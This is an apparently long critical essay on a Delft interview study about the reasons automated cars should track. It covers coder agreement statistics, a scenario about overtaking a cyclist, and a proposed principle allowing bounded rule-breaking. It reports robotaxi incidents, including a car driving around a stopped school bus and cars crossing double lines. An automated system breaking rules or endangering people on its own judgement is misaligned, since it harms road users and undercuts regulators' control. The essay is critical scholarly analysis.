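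| Layer | Reported kappa | Reasons each coder picks | Shared picks by chance | Shared picks implied by kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | 0.77 | 9 | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Tactical | 0.62 | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| Strategic | 0.11–0.22 | 12 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Operational | 0.00–0.18 | 6 | 1 | 1 or 2 |

On these assumptions, strategic reasons would be more common than normative ones, yet the coders agreed on them far less, so rarity can't explain the lower agreement. The coders seem to have had different ideas of what a strategic reason is.

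The operational result is harder to interpret because its kappas are very imprecise. When two coders each call six reasons operational, kappa is 0.04 if they share one reason and 0.23 if they share two, so a single reason changes kappa by more than the width of the range the team reports. Even at the upper end of that range, though, coders disagreed about most of the reasons that either of them called operational.

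The agreement figures for the layers also affect each other. If coders had to choose one layer for each reason, as part of the team's description suggests, then a reason that one coder calls tactical and another operational counts as a disagreement in both layers. One such disagreement barely changes the figure for a common layer but can halve the figure for a rare one. A single kappa across all four layers would have counted it only once. Because the layers are ordered, a weighted kappa would also have treated confusing strategic with operational as a bigger error than confusing neighbouring layers.

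Suryana and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous phrasing by the experts and to reasons that fit more than one layer, such as reasons that are both moral and strategic. They think operational reasons were especially hard to code because such reasons depend so much on context. The definitions may also have contributed. A car carries out every decision by steering, braking or accelerating, so a coder can find something operational in almost any answer.

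The poor agreement matters more for some results than for others. Five of the thirteen categories, including efficiency and control transition, belong to the two layers with poor agreement. An engineer can use expert 5's advice to give a clear takeover warning regardless of which layer it belongs to. But the finding that road users appear in every layer depends on coders being able to tell the layers apart. The claim that normative reasons involve distant people rests on the most reliable layer, though the claim has the circularity problem described earlier.

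Poor agreement would matter most to anyone who uses the layers to settle conflicts between reasons. Under the rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched, a car responds to an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. Suppose a loud takeover alarm would startle the passengers. Comfort is a tactical reason. If the reason for the alarm is operational, comfort is more distant and the rule favours a softer sound. But a coder who thinks the alarm is there to get the passengers home safely would call its reason strategic, and the rule would favour the loud alarm.

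### The steps that the kappas don't cover

All of these figures measure how far the coders agreed when sorting a finished list. They don't measure whether two people reading the same interviews would have written the same list, a step where analysts probably have the most freedom. For example, Expert 1 said the car should consider how other road users interpret the law, because following rules affects whether its behaviour looks safe or fair. One analyst could list this as a single reason, respect for shared expectations, while another could list legality, safety and fairness separately. The coders saw only the first author's list, so they could not disagree about anything the first author had left out or merged.

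In their July 2025 preprint, Suryana and colleagues wrote that each coder reviewed the transcripts separately and identified the considerations, reasons and layers, but they reported no kappa. The published version describes a weaker procedure in more specific terms, and the dissertation repeats that description with the same figures.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that dividing up answers is a source of error. *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* (Lakens, 2026) discusses a 2013 study in which John Campbell and colleagues tested coders on in-depth interviews. Campbell's team blamed much of the unreliability on what they called the unitization problem, meaning that coders disagree about which stretch of text a code applies to. Even with a detailed codebook, their coders agreed only 54% of the time on average.

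The team also reports no agreement figures for several other decisions:

- which reasons to infer when an expert gave none
- which people each reason involved
- how to divide the layers into thirteen categories, which the authors did together

No one outside the author group coded the material, and no coder repeated the work some weeks later to see whether their own decisions had changed. Outsiders can now redo the sorting from the deposited lists, but not the extraction, because the deposit leaves out the recordings and other identifiable material for ethical and legal reasons.

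Two studies give some reason to expect that other coders would agree more on the thirteen topics than on the layers. In a 1997 experiment that Lakens describes, David Armstrong and colleagues gave six researchers the same focus group transcript. The six found much the same basic themes but organised and interpreted them differently. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2025) had two teams independently analyse the same open-ended survey answers about research practices, and the teams reported largely similar themes. A second team reading the Delft interviews would therefore probably also find safety, fairness and traffic rules, but it might well not separate social appropriateness from cultural adaptation, or keep three categories for control of the vehicle. Makel's team attributes part of the agreement to the analysts' similar backgrounds, so a team of lawyers or cyclists' advocates could differ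 more.

### What discussion repairs

The Delft coders sorted the list of reasons separately, then met and talked until they agreed on how to sort each one. Researchers call this consensus coding. It catches slips, such as overlooking half a sentence, and exposes vague definitions, because coders who keep disagreeing about the same layer soon find they understand it differently. It also leaves the team with one set of codes to analyse.

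Discussion can raise agreement a lot. Campbell's coders went from 54% agreement to 96% by talking, resolving 91% of their disagreements. But the 96% doesn't show that other people would reach the same codes, which is the kind of reliability readers usually care about. Coders can agree because one of them had the better argument or because one of them got tired. In the Delft study, the coders agreed completely after discussion because the method required them to continue until they had resolved every disagreement.

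Some studies calculate agreement only after raters have discussed their differences. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) classified 1,350 papers by the human values they addressed, with two raters for each paper. It reports Fleiss' kappas (a version of the statistic for more than two raters) of 0.92 for whether a paper was relevant to values, 0.87 for the broad category of value and 0.79 for the specific value. The raters had already met to resolve their differences, with a third person stepping in where needed, so these kappas mostly measure how much disagreement remained after the meetings. The Delft team's kappas are far lower but more informative, because the team calculated them before discussion.

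Perera and colleagues also ran a pilot on 49 papers, in which raters found that almost any paper could count as relevant to "helpfulness" or "wisdom", because all research tries to advance knowledge. They then tightened the definition so that a paper counted only if its main contribution directly concerned the value, and applied the new definition to the main sample. This would have helped in Delft, where the operational layer has a similar problem. The coders could have discussed half the reasons, rewritten the layer's definition, and sorted the other half separately. A kappa of 0.6 on that second half would have shown that discussion had improved the definition. Without such a test, the coders may have settled each case on its own and would disagree again about the next one.

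Discussion can also introduce new errors. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) questions the common assumption that more coders mean less bias. The problems it covers include unequal power within a team, conformity, and trading, where coders give way on one code in return for another. Unequal power is at least possible in Delft, because all of Suryana's co-authors supervised the doctorate, though nothing in Suryana's paper suggests that anyone gave way for this reason. A record of which codes changed in the meeting, and in whose favour, would let readers check.

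### Whether interpretive research should use these statistics

Some researchers reject agreement statistics for this kind of work. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, a widely used method in which the researcher builds themes through repeated close reading. In *Quality in thematic analysis* they describe ten common problems in studies that claim to follow them. Many of these problems, such as demanding that every study control for "bias", come from assuming that all thematic analysis works the same way.

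Braun and Clarke think that analysts make themes out of the material, using what they know and care about, rather than finding themes already in it. On this view, a traffic psychologist and a lawyer can read the same interview differently without either making a mistake, and both may have learned something from it. A high kappa shows mainly that somebody trained two people to apply the same labels, and the easiest labels to apply consistently are often the shallowest.

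Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe defend measuring agreement between coders in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020). They acknowledge that the practice is controversial but argue that it makes an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. If people working separately reach the same interpretation, it probably isn't peculiar to one researcher. Checking agreement also forces a team to write down what its codes mean, which is useful even if the team never publishes the agreement score.

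Lakens, a psychologist who studies research methods, firmly agrees with O'Connor and Joffe and worries about motivated analysis, because researchers can easily tell the story they want from interviews if nobody else has to be able to find it there. Lakens admits to routinely double-coding published papers but never thinking to do the same with interviews. The essay's remedies are independent analysis by default, shared transcripts where participants agree, and critics paid to look for flaws in a study before it starts.

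*Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* raises a narrower objection that even a supporter of statistics could accept. Halpin distinguishes agreement within the team that built the codebook from agreement that outsiders could reproduce, and warns that using statistics when only the first is in question risks "creating the illusion of rigor". All of the Delft kappas measure the first kind, because the coders also wrote the study. The figures for the normative and tactical layers might well be lower with outside coders.

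Kappa suits the stage of the Delft study's analysis that sorted reasons into four layers defined in advance by a theory. If the layers are supposed to describe reasons in general, other people should be able to use them. Braun and Clarke's objection applies more strongly to the thirteen categories, which the team created by interpretation and for which it calculated no statistics. But the team offers these categories to developers as reasons that a car should track, not as one reading among several, so a manufacturer that builds on them has good grounds to ask whether another team would have found them.

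### Disagreement as information

Suryana and colleagues interpret their low kappas more favourably. They suggest that when arguments concern human values, disagreement between coders can be a sign that the material is open to several readings. They cite another Delft study, *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), which treats disagreement as something to predict rather than remove.

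Its example is an argument for a multi-party political system, which "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator might connect this with universalism, because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another might connect it with achievement and personal security, because a multi-party system could solve problems better. If researchers keep only the majority label, or make the annotators argue until they agree, later users of the data will not know that there were two valid readings.

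Homayounirad and colleagues used a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowd workers had labelled with values from a fixed list. They selected the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most, and the eight most common values. An argument counted as subjective if at least one of the four had labelled it differently from the others. The team then trained language models to predict from the text alone which arguments were subjective. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.80 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Random guessing scored 0.51.

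If all the disagreements had been slips of attention, a model would have had little to learn from in the text, so some arguments do lead annotators to disagree. This doesn't show why, since annotators can disagree about a sentence because it touches on contested values or simply because it is badly written. The best model did worse on the values that annotators disputed most.

The Delft kappas fit the idea that contested values caused the disagreements less well than the team suggests. Agreement was highest in the normative layer, which contains the moral reasons, and contested values should have lowered it most there. Coders may still have disagreed about which value a reason expresses, since the kappas measure only whether they agreed that it was moral. But agreement was lower in the strategic and operational layers, where coders had to judge how immediate a reason is, and that looks more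 like unclear definitions than a clash of values.

The disagreements were still worth keeping. Homayounirad and colleagues propose using predicted disagreement to decide which texts need more annotators, or where the moderator of a public debate should ask a follow-up question. Interviewers can go further because the speaker is still available. If two coders can't agree why expert 6 wanted the car to stop at an empty red light, they can ask expert 6. A published list could also mark which reasons had divided the coders. The Delft table doesn't distinguish reasons that the coders had to argue over from those that everyone placed in the same layer.

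### Language models as coders

Language models can read a set of transcripts in minutes, so researchers might use them to replace the second coder, or even the first. Besides predicting disagreement directly, Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to imitate each of the four annotators, then checked where the imitations gave different answers. If this worked, a researcher could simulate a panel of coders with different outlooks.

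Using models to imitate each annotator worked badly as a way to find disputed arguments. The team tried a separate model for each annotator, one shared model with four outputs, and a single model that received the annotator's identity along with the text. The F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, well below the 0.51 of random guessing. One likely reason is that all four imitations have to be right about the same argument, since a mistake by any of them looks like a difference of opinion. The models were BERT, which dates from 2018, and a small Llama model, so the scores are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do. With those models too, a model's mistakes would have to be told apart from the simulated person's opinions.

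The task in that experiment was also directed coding, with a fixed list of values. Inductive coding is harder to score. If a model produces eleven categories from the Delft interviews and the human team produced thirteen, someone must decide which categories correspond before calculating a kappa, and others could dispute that decision. A fair test would need at least two human teams working separately, so that the model's differences from people could be compared with people's differences from each other.

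The same goes for sorting reasons into layers. A model whose kappa with a Delft coder was 0.15 on operational reasons would be doing about as well as the other humans, but that level of agreement is too low to show that the model sorts reliably. Running one model twice and comparing the results doesn't solve the problem either. Both runs share the same training and are prone to the same errors, so they can agree almost perfectly on a mistaken reading.

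Some researchers argue that certain steps should stay with people however good the models become. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, identify three in qualitative content analysis:

1. Choosing the background knowledge. A person with expertise in the field decides which concepts are relevant before any model uses them.
2. Refining the codebook. A model may propose categories or flag passages that don't fit, but a person accepts, changes or rejects each proposal.
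3. Validating the categories in conversation with the people interviewed, with colleagues or with others who have a stake.

Lehle and Kaesmayr would let a model do the rest, including applying the finished codes to the text. One model helps to build the categories, and a different one, with no access to the first one's working, applies them. Neither can alter the stored definitions, and a person must approve each of the three steps before the software continues. They prefer this to having someone review the model's output because people, including drivers supervising partly automated cars, are poor at monitoring a machine that is usually right.

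The proposal is conceptual, and Lehle and Kaesmayr report no test of it. They argue that a category is adequate if people can defend it to each other, so letting a model decide would abandon that standard. This argument is most convincing for the third step, since a model can't confirm on expert 6's behalf what expert 6 meant. It is less convincing for the second, because people could judge a model's codebook by the same standard afterward, just as reviewers judge codebooks they didn't write.

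The list of three also leaves out the step that the Delft kappas did not cover, in which the analyst infers a reason that the expert did not give. Analysts do this while working through the text, which is the part Lehle and Kaesmayr would delegate to a model. A model will supply a plausible reason every time, so marking each reason as stated or inferred would matter at least as much as it does with human analysts.

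## How experts' reasons about overtaking a cyclist became an order of priority

The thirteen categories cover what the experts thought a car should take into account, but not what it should do when those considerations conflict. To study that, Suryana and colleagues showed the same 18 experts a video of one everyday conflict. They used the answers to derive a principle for when an automated car may break a traffic rule.

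### The car, the cyclist and the empty lane

A passenger is riding to the office in an automated car for an important meeting. At its current speed, the car will arrive in 20 minutes, on time. Then it comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast. The road has solid double yellow lines, which neither direction of traffic may cross, but the opposite lane is currently empty. According to the written description, no safe passing zone is visible, which could mean that overtaking is unsafe here or only that the road markings don't allow it.

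The researchers edited the video from real footage. In the real case the car stayed behind the cyclist for a long time, according to *CARE-Drive* (2026), which uses the same scenario to test AI models.

The description leaves out several details that matter: how long the cyclist will be in the way, the country, any traffic behind the car, and whether the passenger could take the wheel. Each minute behind the cyclist delays the passenger by half a minute, so the total delay could be 30 seconds or, if the cyclist is going all the way to the office, 20 minutes.

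The experts filled these gaps differently, so to some extent they were judging different situations. Expert 13 assumed British law and said that it lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Since the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, that exception would apply only if the car had been travelling below 20 mph. Experts 7 and 15 assumed a strict ban. Five experts assumed that a human could take over.

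### What the car will do and what it should do

Questions 5 to 9 asked for predictions. The first was "what do you believe all traffic participants will do next?", and the others asked about reasons, further influences and possible conflicts. None asked what the car should do, but some experts volunteered an opinion, which Suryana and colleagues coded separately. They sorted the answers by action (stay behind or overtake) and matched the reasons to the thirteen categories:

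- *The car will stay behind.* Experts 2 and 12 said that manufacturers program cars to obey traffic law, and experts 3 and 11 that staying back avoids a collision.
- *The car should stay behind.* Only expert 12, the one specialist in law, said this. This expert thought manufacturers should go on programming cars to follow the rules.
- *The car will overtake.* The most common reasons were saving time, the chance that the driver takes over, and the traffic rules themselves. Expert 14 added that drivers find it uncomfortable to go so slowly on a road built for higher speeds.
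- *The car should overtake.* The article attributes this view to experts 1, 5, 8, 11, 16 and 17. They mentioned smoother traffic, lower emissions, less stress for the cyclist, less frustration for passengers and greater public acceptance.

Many of the answers in the third group are about what human drivers would do. Experts 6, 7, 10, 14 and 15 all described a driver taking the wheel to get past the cyclist, and expert 15 thought the car itself would never cross the line. These answers are useful for designing cars with steering wheels, because they suggest that a very cautious car will provoke takeovers. But they are not evidence that the car should break a rule, because they only predict what an impatient driver will do.

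The experts who said "should" favoured overtaking by six to one, but they were a small, self-selected group. The other eleven might have split quite differently if the interviewer had asked them. We also can't tell from a single lawyer what lawyers in general think.

Expert 11's answers show why it's worth asking about a particular case. In the first part of the interview, this expert said the car should follow traffic rules even when moral guidance is unclear, and Suryana and colleagues cite expert 11 as a supporter of strict rule-following on principle. Yet expert 11 was also among those who wanted the car to cross the double line.

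### Safety as a reason for both actions

Experts cited safety as a reason both to stay behind the cyclist and to overtake. Expert 4 considered overtaking a risky manoeuvre, while expert 17 argued that a slow car disrupts traffic, which causes accidents. Expert 5 thought that following a cyclist for a long time adds to the driver's workload, and expert 8 accepted overtaking if the car kept enough distance from the cyclist.

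Suryana and colleagues conclude that the same reason can support opposite actions depending on how an expert frames the situation. That's true, but much of the disagreement between Experts 4 and 17 is factual. Both want fewer people hurt, but they seem to differ over whether a few seconds in the opposite lane are more dangerous than several minutes of slow traffic. Crash data or a simulation could help settle that. If that is where they differ, a designer doesn't need to rank values to choose between them.

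Some of the reasons for overtaking also support a third option, dropping back. Experts 5, 11 and 17 pointed out that cyclists feel stressed when a car follows too closely. A car can relieve that stress by leaving more space, without crossing any line.

The risk of overtaking depends on how much empty road the car needs. A car going twice as fast as a cyclist gains one metre on the cyclist for every two it travels. If it has to gain 30 metres to pull out, pass and return safely, it needs 60 metres of road. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 60 metres in that time, so the passenger's car needs at least 120 metres of visibly clear road before it starts. An opposite lane that is "currently empty" may not be clear for that far, and double lines are often painted because drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake safely.

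### Priorities in the open answers

Suryana and colleagues looked for an order of priority in two ways. For the first, which they call implicit, they went through the open answers and noted which reason an expert favoured when weighing one against another. For example, an expert who accepted crossing the line to spare the cyclist discomfort had put comfort above the rule. Rejecting overtaking because the law mattered more than saving time meant putting the rule above efficiency. The team concluded that safety consistently came first, that the duty to follow traffic rules was conditional, and that efficiency and comfort mattered only if safety allowed.

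The claim about traffic rules has less support than it seems to. The article cites experts 6, 7, 13 and 16 for the view that crossing the line can be justified. But expert 13 thought crossing was legal, and expert 7 was describing how drivers weigh the risk of breaking a rule against being late. Expert 6 said that waiting beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers, which is at least partly a prediction about how people would react. Of the four, only expert 16 is also recorded as saying that the car should overtake. Better evidence comes from the six experts who said it should, three of whom acknowledged that overtaking might break the law.

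Ranking safety first is better supported, but almost anyone would do the same. Taken literally, putting safety first would rule out overtaking, because moving into the opposite lane always adds some risk. Experts 6, 8 and 10 accepted overtaking if the lane was clear, the gap was wide enough or nobody was put at risk, so they presumably meant that the risk should stay below some acceptable level. The interviews don't provide that level, which a designer needs to know.

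### Ranking the cyclist, the policymaker and the passenger

The second way was explicit. The interviewer described three people, each with one wish:

- The passenger wants to pass the cyclist and get to the office on time.
- The cyclist wants the car to keep a safe distance.
- The road policymaker wants the car and the cyclist to stay in their lanes, for everyone's safety.

Question 10, "whose intentions should be given the most importance?", called for a moral judgement, unlike the earlier questions. Seventeen experts ranked the three. Expert 2 refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations, not a trade-off between preferences, should determine what the car does.

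Twelve experts put the cyclist first, five put the policymaker first, and nobody put the passenger first. Suryana and colleagues summarise the result as an order of priority in which the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, the safety of the road system second and individual convenience last.

The published totals show more than this summary does. Because nobody put the cyclist last or the passenger first, only three of the six possible orders remain, and the totals fix how many experts chose each. A later question described three manoeuvres, each of which satisfies two of the wishes and neglects the third, so each order also points to a manoeuvre:

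| Order of importance | Experts | Manoeuvre that neglects only the last wish |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Overtake in the opposite lane |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |

The team's summary uses the order in the second row, which only five of the 17 experts chose. This order still represents the group fairly, because a majority preferred the cyclist to the policymaker (12 to 5) and the policymaker to the passenger (10 to 7). But the second majority is weak, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 63% of the time if every expert had chosen by tossing a coin.

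The table also differs from the open answers on whether the car should overtake. Ten experts ranked the passenger's wish last, which suggests that the car should stay behind, but six of the seven who volunteered an opinion wanted it to overtake. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the ranking left out the traffic behind and the environment, which several experts had given as reasons to overtake, and because an expert can think a wish important without wanting it to determine what the car does.

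Question 12 asked the experts to rank the three manoeuvres directly. Their answers could have cleared this up, but neither the published article nor the July 2025 preprint by Suryana and colleagues reports them.

The wording gave the cyclist and the policymaker a wish for safety and the passenger a wish for punctuality. Most people would rank avoiding an injury above avoiding a late arrival, whoever held those wishes. The experts said that a cyclist has no protection while a passenger sits inside a vehicle, and also that arriving on time matters less than somebody's safety. So the study can't show how much the cyclist ranked above the passenger because of being vulnerable, and how much because of being assigned the wish for safety.

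Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the passenger's wishes. They might ask some experts to rank the cyclist against a passenger on the way to hospital, or against one afraid of a head-on collision. The second passenger's wish would be quite reasonable, since their car would move into the opposite lane. If the cyclist still came first, vulnerability would be the likelier explanation.

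### The three-part principle

Suryana and colleagues combined the two analyses into a principle with three parts:

1. The car must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users above the interests of better protected people, including its own passengers.
2. It should obey the law by default. It may deviate, within tight limits, if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable users or harm collective interests, for example by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks to others. Safety must be fully maintained throughout.
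3. Any deviation should serve the public good and not just the convenience of the car's occupants.

The preprint had drawn a more permissive principle from the same interviews. Under that principle, the car should favour "pragmatic actions" when strict obedience to the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as it stayed safe. The principle didn't require these actions to serve the public good. The preprint didn't analyse the ranking, which may explain some of the change. Still, the experts' answers evidently fit more than one principle, and the earlier one might well have allowed the passenger with the meeting to overtake.

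Under the published version, the car should probably stay behind the cyclist. The meeting is not by itself a reason to overtake, the description mentions no queue of traffic, and the car can give the cyclist more room by dropping back. Expert 12 gave the same answer, although the second part of the principle draws on experts who wanted the car to overtake. The answer could change if ten vehicles were waiting behind.

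The third part is also easy to satisfy. It forbids breaking a rule for the occupants' convenience *alone*, and nearly any overtaking improves traffic flow a little, so a manufacturer that wanted to please its passengers could almost always cite a public benefit. A stricter version would require the public benefit to be large enough to justify the manoeuvre even if the passengers gained nothing.

The principle partly conflicts with the rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched, in which a more distant reason takes priority over a more immediate one. Traffic law is among the most distant reasons and comfort is a tactical one, so under their rule the car would not cross the line just to make the cyclist more comfortable. If a car may break the law to spare people discomfort, the more immediate reason takes priority instead. The principle and the rule agree only where the car breaks traffic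 law to protect someone vulnerable, since that protection can also count as a distant moral reason. Suryana and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as echoing and complementing Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's model.

### From what experts think to what a car ought to do

Twelve of the 17 experts put the cyclist first, but concluding that a car ought to do the same requires a premise connecting their opinions to what is right. Suryana and colleagues take that premise from the tracking condition of meaningful human control, which holds that a car ought to respond to the relevant human reasons. Experts can help to identify those reasons. The team considers this a more practical basis than abstract moral theory or the crowdsourced preferences that other researchers have collected about crash dilemmas.

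They also claim less than the word "principle" suggests, presenting it as a guide for research and design derived from one scenario. They acknowledge that reading priorities into open answers involves interpretation, and they recommend testing the order on larger groups. These limits are sensible, but they don't supply the missing premise. People could still be wrong even if a larger survey showed more precisely what they think.

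The distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which the team takes from Veluwenkamp (2022), makes the gap easiest to see. Motivating reasons are states of mind, usually a belief together with a desire, while normative reasons are facts that count in favour of doing something. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but misjudge what those facts count in favour of.

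Experts can be wrong about the facts or about what the facts justify. For example, expert 17 might be wrong that following a cyclist slowly causes accidents, or might be right about that but wrong to think that preventing those accidents justifies crossing the line.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to follow normative reasons, because the theory draws on accounts of moral responsibility that require people to be able to respond to such reasons. On those accounts, an addict acts on motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire for the drug, but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Similarly, a car that simply followed people's intentions would reproduce their mistakes.

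Yet Question 10 asked the experts to rank *intentions*, which the team used as stand-ins for reasons to make the question easier to understand. On Veluwenkamp's account, a car shouldn't track intentions. For example, the policymaker may intend that "everyone should stay in their lane" because drivers can't see far enough ahead on this stretch. The line is then a warning, and the car has a strong safety reason to stay behind the cyclist. But the line could also be left over from an old road layout, and then the only reason to respect it is the general value of obeying the law. An expert who ranks the policymaker's intention can't tell which reason applies.

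The best philosophical defence of the study treats the experts' opinions as evidence of what is right, not as what makes it right, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence of what is wrong with a patient. Agreement among the experts strengthens that evidence if they are reliable and think independently. If 17 experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 80% of the time. That falls to about 20% if each expert has only a 40% chance of being right.

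It's reasonable to think that these experts do better than chance on the factual parts of the answers, such as how cyclists react to a car behind them, but nobody has a track record on the moral parts. Their errors are also probably related, because some of them recommended one another for the study. The defence is therefore strongest where all 17 agreed to put the cyclist above the passenger, and weakest on the 10 to 7 split that decides whether the law outranks the passenger's meeting.

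A related defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He described moral reasoning as starting with considered judgements about cases, drafting a general principle that fits them, testing it on new cases, and revising either the judgements or the principle, whichever seems less secure. He called the result reflective equilibrium. On this view interviews are a proper place to start, but Suryana and colleagues have done only the first half of the process. They could show the experts the principle, point out that it seems to keep the car behind the cyclist, and ask whether they want to revise the principle or their judgement about overtaking.

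Some philosophers, called reason internalists, reject Veluwenkamp's starting point and hold that a person's reasons always depend on that person's motivations. If they are right, interviews would bring researchers closer to the reasons themselves, but researchers would have to interview cyclists and passengers, because the reasons would depend on their motivations. Veluwenkamp adds that many internalists mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, which interviews don't reveal either.

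Even perfect knowledge of the normative reasons might not settle the matter. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Atay Kozlovski replies to Veluwenkamp that such reasons often leave a choice open. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The same may sometimes be true of waiting behind a cyclist and carefully overtaking.

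Kozlovski discusses Ruth Chang's view that a person facing such a choice can settle it by committing to one option. That makes sense for a career, but a manufacturer's commitment would also bind the cyclist, who had no say in it. If reasons really can't settle the choice, whoever makes it needs legitimate authority, and a legislature has a better claim to that than a panel of vehicle specialists.

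### Rule-breaking by automated cars in 2025 and 2026

A similar incident had already happened in San Francisco in April 2024. A robotaxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, crossed a double yellow line to pass a group of riders and drove at least a block on the wrong side. Waymo said the car had moved over out of concern for the riders but stayed in the opposite lane too long, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The riders were on electric scooters and unicycles, and several cars came towards the taxi during its half minute or so in the opposite lane, according to heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*. The car was, by Waymo's account, following the first part of the principle, but the manoeuvre did not meet the condition that safety be fully maintained.

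Waymo's cars will now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes the company's effort to make them "confidently assertive". This resembles the second part of the principle, since a car stuck behind a truck holds up other traffic. But a stopped truck is an easier case than a moving cyclist, because passing it takes less road and endangers no rider.

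Meanwhile, the law in California, where many of these cars operate, was becoming stricter. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because state law required a ticket to go to a driver or operator. Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* quotes the police as saying that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". A law due to take effect in 2026 would let them report such violations to the Department of Motor Vehicles. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) describes the same law as allowing police to cite the manufacturer. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, states and police forces were still working out how to punish these companies.

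Regulators have also acted against more dangerous behaviour. In 2025 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

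A fair test of the principle would be a case in which a car safely broke a rule for other people's benefit and still came before a regulator or a court. None of these cases meets that description. The U-turn served no obvious public good, and the first part of the principle already forbids driving past children as they leave a bus.

Regulators don't always want cars to be cautious. A new California rule penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The state has decided in advance that first responders' access outweighs the reasons for a car to stay put, whereas the Delft principle would leave that judgement to the manufacturer.

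Scale is one argument for the state's approach. A police officer can choose not to stop a driver who edges over a double line to give a cyclist room, and that decision affects one driver, whereas a manufacturer's decision applies to its whole fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA. If they crossed a double line once every thousand miles, they would do so 2,000 times a week, under a policy that the company had chosen beforehand and might have to defend in court.

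Suryana and colleagues seem to accept some of this, since they recommend that policymakers let automated cars be flexible "within regulated bounds". Legislators could set those bounds by writing the exceptions themselves. According to expert 13, British law does this for slow cyclists. The car could then overtake legally when the road was clear, and its manufacturer would not have to decide when the public good justifies breaking the law.

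## What specialists mean by human control of military systems

Suryana and colleagues took their definition of meaningful human control from an existing theory, but specialists in the debate on weapons still use the term in different ways. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed 12 experts to find out what they consider when they compare human control across systems. The three work at TNO (a Dutch research organisation), UNSW Canberra and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

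Four of the experts came from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four from engineering and AI, three from philosophy and one from the military. All worked in Australia or the Netherlands and had more than ten years' experience. The paper lists no lawyers, although it names law as one of the fields that shape the debate.

The interviewers used the repertory grid technique and never asked for a definition of control. The American psychologist George Kelly published the technique in 1955 as a way to learn how someone sees the world from the comparisons they make.

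### How a repertory grid works

Kelly thought that people understand things through contrasts, such as safe versus risky, and are usually unaware of the contrasts they use. He called each contrast a construct. A construct needs two poles because each gives the other its meaning. For example, someone who contrasts continuous control with control in advance means something different by "continuous control" than someone who contrasts it with no control.

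An interview goes like this:

1. The interviewer shows the expert three cases.
2. The expert picks two that are alike in some way and says how the third differs.
3. The expert names the two poles of that contrast.
4. The interviewer shows another three cases, and they continue until the expert has no new contrasts to offer.
5. The expert rates every case on every construct, from 1 (fits the first pole) to 5 (fits the second).

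Each expert practised for about ten minutes on a cat, a dog, a fish and an elephant. Given the cat, the dog and the elephant, for example, an expert might say that the first two make suitable pets and the elephant doesn't. The interviewers then moved on to eight systems:

- a car with a human driver
- the Reaper, an armed drone that trained operators fly remotely
- an anti-radar munition that circles for up to two hours and attacks a radar whose signature the operator entered before launch
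- a hypothetical mini drone that searches for one person's face and kills that person
- a general-purpose robot that follows written prompts through a language model
- a robot teammate, illustrated with a scene from *Terminator*
- a cyberattack agent based on Stuxnet, a virus that spread widely but attacked only uranium centrifuges
- a "cogwar" agent that spreads false stories on social media and learns which messages persuade people

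There are 56 ways to choose three cases from eight, but earlier research suggests that 7 to 10 sets of three usually bring out all of a person's constructs. Here are four rows from one expert's grid:

| Construct (1 to 5) | Car | Reaper | Radar munition | Mini drone | Prompted robot | Teammate | Cyber agent | Cogwar agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High to low moral permissibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
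| Continuous to prior control | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
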